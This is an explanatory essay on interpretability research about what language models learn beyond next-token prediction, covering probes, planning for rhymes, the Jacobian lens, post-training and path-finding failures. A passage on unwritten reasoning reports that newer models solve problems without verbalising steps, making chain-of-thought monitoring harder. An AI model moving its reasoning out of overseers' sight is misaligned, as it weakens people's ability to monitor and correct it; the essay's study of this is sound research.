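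Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of Vafa and colleagues' orbit result to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with random starting vectors, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors only roughly ($R^2 = 0.86$), which matters because calculating the force accurately requires accurate distances.

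Liu and colleagues trained new models on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs. With a context of 100 positions, the size and shape of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.998$), and forces less accurately (about 0.9). With a context of only two positions, forces were easier to read than the ellipse. The long-context models also predicted orbits more accurately.

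An ellipse and the planet's place on it can determine future positions just as well as Newton's forces. Prediction alone therefore doesn't favour the description a physicist would choose, and a model can have a coherent hidden state that differs from the one researchers test for. The short-context result is weaker evidence that the model computes forces. Acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

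which is a weighted sum of the model's two inputs and its output. A linear probe could recover this even if the model never used force as a separate step, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the transfer test.

### Why the tests can disagree

Probes test whether a state is readable, and interventions test whether the model uses it on the task it already performs. The transfer test measures how the model generalises from a few examples of a new task, so a model can do well on probes and interventions and still fail the transfer test.

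Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation encodes the set of legal moves as a vector of length 3 and the board's other details as a perpendicular vector of length 1. Take two boards with the same legal moves but perpendicular vectors for the details. A probe can tell them apart perfectly, and editing the details could still affect the model's later predictions. But the dot product of the two activations is 9, and each has a squared length of 10. By the rule for linear readouts given earlier, a training step on one board changes the output on the other 90% as much as on the first.

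A readout trained on only a few examples would therefore treat the boards as nearly the same, but with enough contrasting examples it could learn to tell them apart. The calculation ignores how fine-tuning changes earlier layers, but it shows how the Othello results can all be true.

Vafa and colleagues' data support this reading. When they fine-tuned Othello models to say which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. Pretraining had given the model useful information about the board, even though the random-label test showed no preference for generalising by board. The advantage of their test over a probe is that it depends only on which move histories lead to the same board, not on how researchers describe the state.

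### Hidden states in language models

In the small experiments, researchers could calculate the correct belief at every token because they knew the hidden process. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues also point out that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

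*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided the first problem by adding a hidden variable to generated text. Jerpelea steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

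Jerpelea knew the steering rules and Gemma's probabilities, and so could calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active. A linear probe on the new model recovered this belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the active direction correctly 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. But a probe on a control model, trained on text whose direction could jump anywhere, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising signs of the current direction, and a smaller part from having learned which direction is likely to follow.

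The eight states also formed a ring in the model's activations. To avoid traces of the previous state, Jerpelea averaged activations only from text before the first switch. A circle in the true order explained 38% of the variance between the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. An average order would explain 29%, because a circle takes up two of the seven dimensions that eight points can span. In the control models, the true order did not explain the most variance. The ring is a small part of the geometry, but it shows that the way a hidden variable changes over time can help shape how a model represents its values.

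In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number probabilities closely matched the distribution. Its activations lay on curves that followed the mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean moved quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle.

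Steering in a straight line from one mean to another also made the spread too large, but steering along the curve mostly avoided this. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can infer and update unstated quantities from its prompt. But because the mean and spread also determine the next-number probabilities, the experiment can't separate a belief about the source from the prediction itself, as comparing the histories 01 and 10 can.

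The hardest task is finding belief states in ordinary text without knowing what they are about. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape encodes a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

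Only one candidate, whose corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, also had support from steering. It scored 0.42 in the steering test, not far above the best random group's 0.36. Its predictive advantage held only near the corners. In the interior, where the model would be uncertain between the options, a single feature predicted better. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

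## Planning ahead and reasoning in intermediate layers

A model can hold information about text it hasn't written yet, such as the word that will complete a rhyme. Next-token training can encourage this.

### Gradients from later tokens

The loss on a passage adds up the losses at all its positions. Let $h_s$ be the activation vector at position $s$ in some middle layer, and $L_t$ the loss at position $t$. Later tokens can read $h_s$ through attention, so its gradient has two parts:

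$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s} = \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial h_s} + \sum_{t>s}\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_s}$$

In an attention head, the token at $t$ adds up value vectors $W_V h_s$ with weights $a_{ts}$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $L_t$ with respect to that sum, and we hold the weights fixed, the head passes back

$$a_{ts}\,W_V^\top g_t$$

to $h_s$. The more strongly a later token attends to position $s$, the more its errors shape what the model computes there.

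Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has room to compute only one of two properties. The first lowers the loss at the current token by 0.05 but doesn't help with later tokens. The second doesn't help with the current token but lowers the loss at each of ten later tokens by 0.01. Ordinary training favours the second because its total reduction in loss is larger, at 0.10.

Next-token training rewards a model for preparing information that helps it predict later tokens, but not for choosing words that make its own later words easier to predict. The later tokens come from existing text, regardless of what the model predicted. Post-training on the model's own answers can reward such choices. A model that begins a line in a way that suits the coming rhyme may simply be predicting how people who plan their rhymes write.

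### Preparation or by-product

Information computed at one token can help a model predict later tokens even if it wasn't computed for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why such information is present. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the current token because it will be useful for later tokens, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes features for the current prediction, and the same features happen to help later.

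To separate the two, they trained transformers "myopically". Later tokens could still read earlier activations, but training blocked the second part of the gradient above, so each activation was optimised only for the loss at its own position. In the invented example, myopic training would favour the first property. They call the increase in loss over ordinary training the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much the model gains from pre-caching.

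Transformers learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that they could not solve any other way. On ordinary text, GPT-2 gained little from pre-caching, which favours breadcrumbs for models of that size, but larger models gained more. Even when the average gain is small, pre-caching could still matter a great deal in rare places, such as the end of a line of verse.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's activations before the output into a small set of codes. It then measures the mutual information between these codes and the tokens the model goes on to generate, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. On text from a formal grammar, the codes contained information mainly about the next few tokens, and this information declined steadily with distance. On a path-finding task, where choosing the first step can require knowing the whole route,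 the codes contained comparatively high information about tokens much further ahead.

The difference between the tasks suggests that models look ahead when the task requires it, but this evidence is only correlational. If the prompt largely determines the route, a representation of the prompt will also contain information about the route, even if the model hasn't worked out the route yet.

### A rhyme before the line

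Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when writing a rhyming couplet. They gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced the second line, they built a substitute for its feed-forward layers out of sparse features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the result by intervening on the original model.

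Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The wording changed well before the final word, so the candidate rhyme had influenced the earlier words too. Injecting a word that doesn't rhyme, such as "green", could also produce a sensible line ending with that word. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

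This is good evidence that the model can choose the last word of a line in advance and write towards it. The first word of the second line hardly depends on whether the line will end in "rabbit" or "habit", so pre-caching is a more natural explanation than breadcrumbs. But nobody can tell which part of the gradient produced the features without changing the training.

It is less clear how often models plan this way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute network may have failed to capture the plan. Rhyme is also an unusually favourable case, since few words fit the end of the line. A feature for one future word is also much more limited than a plan for a whole paragraph.

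### Two facts in one pass

The same study looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the answer in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin, though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Alternatively, it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

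The model used both routes. Features for Texas fed into features for producing "Austin", and a weaker path led from Dallas to Austin without going through the state. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, including places that aren't American states, although some needed much stronger injections. The later steps therefore take the place as an input and look up its capital. The researchers chose a handful of substitutions on one kind of question, so the results show that the mechanism exists but don't establish a success rate.

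Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the case study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using individual neurons. Small sets of neurons mapped the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. The middle step is therefore not an artefact of one company's model or of the original study's learned features.

### What the Jacobian lens averages

Both methods take a lot of work for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers designed to read such middle steps directly from an activation.

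Suppose we slightly change the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these shifts for small changes. The lens averages the Jacobian over positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 prompts:

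$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this one matrix, then apply the model's usual normalisation and output matrix $U$:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

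Averaging Jacobians across contexts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a certain direction raises the score of "France" by 0.4 in every context. In the 1% of contexts that call for a capital, it also raises the score of "Paris" by 3. The average increase is 0.4 for "France" and 0.03 for "Paris", so the lens labels the direction "France". Using the Jacobian from a single question about capitals would have produced the label "Paris".

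The older logit lens applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity. It gives similar results near the output but becomes less reliable in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's final output. On questions that require an intermediate step the model doesn't write out, it tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

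### Swapping a middle step

Each token $w$ has a lens vector $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is its row in the output matrix. To replace one concept with another, the researchers put the two lens vectors into the columns of a matrix $V$, find the activation's coordinates along them, and exchange the coordinates:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. The part of the activation that is perpendicular to both lens vectors stays the same.

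Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the matching new answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

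The model evidently uses the animal before it has the number of legs, because swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer directly. If the "ant" vector had worked only because it already contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In a longer calculation, $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the lens's top result for Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later (on a scale where the whole model has 100), and 49 only near the output. Patching activations confirmed this order.

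The researchers also tested rhyme again. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "coming fight". After they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The plan therefore seems to affect the word before the rhyme, but this test is weaker than the one on Haiku, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues changed the features only at the line break. Here the researchers applied the swap at every token, including the one just before "morning", and adding "light" there might favour "morning" by association alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyme edits add some support from a separate method.

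A middle step is more useful if different calculations can use it in the same format. To test whether they can, the researchers applied one swap, such as "France" for "China", to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Number words did particularly badly, either because the model represents small numbers differently or because it calculates with them outside the part of the activation that the lens can read.

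### A small part of the activation

Only about 25 lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so they overlap, and the researchers treat them as a subset of the model's superposed features.

To compare the part of the representation that the lens reads with the rest, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate step without using the lens. They then split the probe's direction into a component made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens component explained roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping along this component changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.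 Most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the part that the lens reads.

The workspace paper's title compares this part to the global workspace in neuroscience, a small store of information that many separate brain processes can use. The researchers limit the comparison to function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

Some tasks don't depend on the representation that the lens detects. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in its lens readings whatever the question. Replacing it with "French" made the model say that the passage was French and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently also represents the language in another form that the swap doesn't change.

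Line breaks show the same split more clearly. While the model was wrapping text to a fixed width, no character counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered "46" and counts did appear in the lens. The same swap then changed its answer to "65". Gurnee and colleagues found a curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a model can use such information to predict text without needing it in a form that can be read with the lens. Something's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't computing it.

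The researchers also deleted the ten most active lens vectors at every token, apart from those for words the model was about to write. Deleting them over the widest range of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on finding an answer in a given text. At most positions in ordinary text, predictions changed much less than on the two-step questions, which suggests that most next-token prediction needs little of this kind of reasoning.

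Some of the lens's readings make no sense, those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and a concept without a one-token name can appear only as fragments. Ayonrinde and Lindsey addressed part of this problem with the J++ lens, in Anthropic's October 2026 update. The original lens weights every position equally when it averages gradients, although some positions have very noisy gradients. For example, if 99 positions give a derivative of 0.4 and one gives $-60$, the average is about $-0.2$, which has the wrong sign.

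The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It also changes how derivatives pass back through the layers and filters out spurious tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It is still a single matrix per layer that produces a list of tokens, so it can't show how the listed concepts relate to one another.

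Most of the swap and deletion experiments use Anthropic's own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Deleting the lens vectors hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school-level maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so it can do only so many sequential steps before it must produce a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it, so the model doesn't have to hold everything in its activations.

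Newer models depend less on written reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Its written reasoning is therefore a less complete record for anyone monitoring the model. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

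Better next-token prediction seems to be part of why models reason better without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity before post-training improved this kind of reasoning, as did some architectural changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and argues that all leading developers should publish these figures for their models.

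Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have trained on more data, so a correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning doesn't show that better prediction causes the reasoning. The scores also don't show whether a model carried out more steps in its layers or had memorised more direct links, like the one from Dallas to Austin. Swapping the middle steps would help to distinguish these, since the swap shouldn't change an answer that came only from a memorised link.

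## Whether "next-token predictor" describes what was learned

People who call a language model a next-token predictor, often with "just" in front, may be making any of four claims:

- **Format:** the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.
- **Objective:** training fitted those probabilities to text that people wrote.
- **Mechanism:** inside, the model uses only surface statistics about which words go together.
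- **Limit:** a system trained this way can't do more than imitate its training text.

The format claim is true of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The other claims don't follow from it, and each needs its own evidence.

### Any text fits the format

Imagine a writer who produces only three texts: "eat an apple" 30% of the time, "eat a pear" 50% and "buy a pear" 20%. The writer always picks the fruit first and then fits the other words to it. We can still write the result as next-token probabilities. "Eat" comes first 80% of the time, and "an" follows it in $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$ of those cases, so

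$$P(\text{eat an apple}) = P(\text{eat})\,P(\text{an}\mid\text{eat})\,P(\text{apple}\mid\text{eat an}) = 0.8 \times 0.375 \times 1 = 0.3$$

The other two texts have probabilities $0.8 \times 0.625 \times 1 = 0.5$ and $0.2 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.2$. A program that samples one token at a time from these next-token probabilities produces the texts in the same proportions as the writer, even though the writer worked backwards from the last word.

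The same rule, called the chain rule of probability, works for any distribution over texts of any length:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The format therefore allows any text, including sonnets and proofs. But Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this defence shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not that training will find them.

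### What post-training changes

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context in the training text. After pretraining, the model estimates how a document would continue, which may not be what a user wants. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), gave GPT-2, which had no post-training, the prompt "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with invented details about someone "elected to Congress in 1887". GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper acknowledges, but even a perfect predictor of documents would often follow a question with something other than its answer.

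Post-training usually starts with examples of instructions and good replies, using the same loss as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then changes the objective. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described the version that uses human feedback, in which people's judgements are used to train a reward function that then scores the model's answers. For tasks such as maths, the reward can come from checking the result.

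In its simplest form, reinforcement learning moves the score of each token $w$ in proportion to

$$A\,(q_w - p_w)$$

Pretraining uses the same formula with $A = 1$ and sets $q_w$ to 1 for the token somebody wrote. Here $q_w$ is 1 for the token the model sampled, and $A$ is the reward for the whole answer minus the reward for a typical one. An early token becomes more likely if answers containing it tend to get a higher reward than a typical answer, even if people rarely write that token.

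Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best probability for an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained probability, $R$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained model follows a question with its correct answer 2% of the time, that this answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The exponential is then about 22,000, and the probability of the answer rises from 2% to 99.8%. Documents still follow the question with its answer only 2% of the time, so the new number doesn't estimate how people continue text.

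A reader objected below Piper's article that all language models remain next-token predictors, because fine-tuning only shifts the distribution and almost all the information is already in the pretrained model. The formula partly supports this objection because $\pi_0$ remains in it. An answer that starts at one in a trillion would still be below one in ten million after the same training. The evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing neurons also fits the objection better than Piper's claim that almost all intelligent behaviour comes from later training. But the reader is defending the format claim and a claim about where the model's information came from, and neither implies that the final probabilities are a prediction of anyone's text.

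### The case for caution about meaning

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known statement of the mechanism claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. They view language as pairing forms with meanings, and argue that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms.

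They also explain why fluent output would look meaningful anyway. Readers automatically build a partial model of whoever wrote a text, including what that person believes and intends, even when nobody wrote it. Fluency can therefore hide errors, as when Facebook's translation system turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and police arrested him.

This second argument is still a good reason not to judge a model by how its text reads. To avoid this, Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how these systems work before using words such as "knows" or "believes". The advice doesn't require the mechanism claim to be true. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots, but finds little reason to take their statements about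 their own consciousness at face value.

Human comparisons can also mislead researchers in less obvious ways. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) give the example of assuming that a model must reason in natural language. That assumption is risky because researchers have swapped intermediate reasoning steps inside Claude when it wrote out no reasoning.

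The argument from form has held up less well. Bender, Gebru and colleagues inferred that generated text can't be based on any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The Othello transformer received only sequences of moves, yet editing its representation of the board changed which moves it predicted. A model can therefore learn about a hidden state from form alone. The board representation doesn't give the model communicative intent or make anyone accountable for its output, so it doesn't answer those parts of their argument.

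*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, separates seven claims that people make with the phrase. It rejects outright the claim that language models are Markov chains over tokens, in which fixed statistics about recent tokens determine the next one. This needs a small correction, because a model with a fixed maximum context is formally a Markov chain if the whole context counts as its state. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, a table of those states would need about $10^{4699}$ rows. No model can store such a table or be trained on enough text to fill it, so the weights have to compute the probabilities some other way. According to the post, improving the models can't refute another of the claims, that reasoning requires social accountability. Experiments on activations can't settle that claim either, because it concerns the role people give a model.

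### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Sutskever argued to Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's words depend on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model that predicts the words well enough must have captured something about those causes. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a physics professor thinks silently about a student's question before answering. The transcript doesn't include the thinking, so a model has to get from the question to the answer in some other way.

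This is a strong argument against the idea that prediction must be shallow. Its weak point is the phrase "well enough", because a model can do well on average while failing on rare cases. Even excellent prediction doesn't determine how the model represents the cause. The transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but didn't produce Newton's law when researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces.

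Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. The essay adds that, according to one influential theory, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. As an example from a language model, it describes how Claude uses a rotating curve to compare a line's length with the page width. Choosing a line break is next-token prediction, but nobody could have guessed that mechanism from the training loss.

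The analogy is an equally strong argument against inferring either a shallow mechanism or a good one from the training objective. The essay's further suggestion that the model's internals probably look like a world model therefore needs separate evidence.

### Same output, different insides

A small example shows why the loss can't decide between mechanisms. Suppose a network has to compute $y = 2|x|$. One solution first computes the absolute value and then doubles it:

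$$u = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = 2u$$

Another solution treats the two sides separately:

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Both networks compute the exact answer for every input, so any loss that depends only on the output is the same for both. Suppose the task changes to $3|x|$ and the new training examples are all positive. In the first network, changing the weight on $u$ from 2 to 3 also corrects the output for every negative input. The second network can fit the new examples by changing only its weight for positive inputs, which leaves its outputs for negative inputs wrong.

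In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference of this kind between two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel shows its whole behaviour. Each neuron's activity can also be viewed as an image.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, without a fixed goal. For the second, Kumar and colleagues started the same architecture from new random weights and used gradient descent to copy the first network's finished skull. The two pictures look identical.

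In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons affect the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The network trained by gradient descent has a patchwork of unrelated patterns and becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing its weights distorts the picture. The contrast remained when researchers examined other combinations of neurons or changed many weights in random directions, so a poor choice of axes is unlikely to explain it.

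Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes others. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of this. In earlier work, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method with a finished image as a fixed target, and the resulting networks were larger than the originals. In Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

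It is much less clear how far this applies to language models. The skull network trained on every input it would receive, so it never had to generalise, whereas a language model mostly receives text it hasn't seen before. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on a huge number of skulls would eventually learn symmetry as a single rule.

GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This behavioural evidence is consistent with the model using different procedures for office supplies and animals, but also with it using one unreliable procedure that the wording affected. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could mean that it had one general procedure or more special cases.

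Evidence from inside trained networks is mixed on whether they learn general mechanisms or many narrow rules. Small transformers trained by gradient descent first memorised sums, then learned a shared circular code for them, and Llama uses the same neurons to add months and plain numbers. But the Othello model seems to work out the state of its board using many narrow rules. Researchers therefore have to examine each mechanism separately, because they can't tell from a model's overall loss which kind they'll find.

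### Errors that follow probability

The training objective can affect which errors a model makes, even if it doesn't determine the mechanism the model learns. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argue this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which explains language models by their training task, training data and architecture. They expect a model to do better when the task, input or answer is common in text, even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. One such task is rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet.

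A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a similar wrong one by 9 to 1. If both words are equally common, the model should usually choose the right one. If the wrong word is 100 times as common, a model that combines the evidence from the letters with word frequency gets odds of 9 to 100 for the right word and will usually choose the wrong one. This would be sensible for ordinary text with typing errors, but it's a mistake for a code with one correct answer.

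*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained for reasoning. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on probable examples and tasks, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them, so post-training had weakened the effect of probability without removing it. Since o1 dates from 2024, this is only weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

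Models without reasoning training show a similar pattern. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaces common words with rare ones in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one set of passive sentences, the average score of seven base models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest ones. In a set of sentences with "there" as the subject, the average rose from 86.0% to 88.6% when researchers scored the models' probabilities. It fell from 88.5% to 76.1% when six of the models had to answer yes or no. A model may thus have grammatical information that it fails to use in its answer. *FreqBLiMP* warns against reading such drops as purely a loss of grammatical knowledge.

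These results support a modest version of the limit claim, that the objective makes some errors more likely. McCoy and colleagues add that recognising models as statistical predictors makes their successes more impressive, because the pretraining objective does not require models to learn rot-13.

### When the correct answer gives too much away

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task on which next-token training fails although a simple solution exists. The graph has the same shape as the one Noroozizadeh and colleagues used, with paths of equal length leading out from a centre, but each prompt describes a new graph. The prompt lists the graph's links in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The simple solution is to follow the links back from the goal to the centre and then write that path in reverse.

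During training, the model predicts each node given all the correct earlier nodes. Only the first node after the centre requires knowing which path leads to the goal. The model can find every later node by following the one link that leads onwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn the easy method. It has to learn the whole backward search from one token, and an error at any step makes that token wrong. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, only one of the $10^5$ combinations would improve the loss.

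The experiments matched this account. Models trained on 200,000 graphs fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right path about as often as chance, or $1/d$ for $d$ paths. This happened with GPT-2 and with Mamba, which isn't a transformer. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurred even with two short paths. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started the models on a wrong path, the models almost always followed it to its end.

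Two changes to the training show why the models failed. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. When the researchers hid the correct earlier nodes and asked for the whole path at once, some models learned it on easier graphs, although most couldn't fit even the training data. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, and gradient descent could find it. The models failed because they were trained on correct prefixes in an order that hid the useful steps.

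This is the best evidence here that the objective can prevent learning, but it doesn't show that next-token training can never produce planning. Claude's rhymes show that a model can prepare for a later word before writing it, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models solved a version of the path task in which they had memorised the graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that writing out intermediate steps can make such problems learnable. They suspect that training on novels has a similar flaw, because a model can learn to resolve a plot from the backstory already on the page without learning to plan that backstory, but they acknowledge that this would be hard to test.

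### What predictors could do by late 2026

A common argument for a hard limit is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

As Bachmann and Nagarajan explain, this assumes that nothing catches the errors. A system that checks its work can go back and try again.

In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its main library, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines. Even at one error per million lines, the chance of writing that many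 without a mistake would be about 4 in 100 million. But Lean checks every step, so a failed attempt takes time and doesn't invalidate the rest.

The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text. That refutes the strong form of the limit claim, that a system built from a next-token predictor can only repeat what people have already worked out. It doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough, because Claude is a post-trained model and a computer could check its proof step by step. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to his account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

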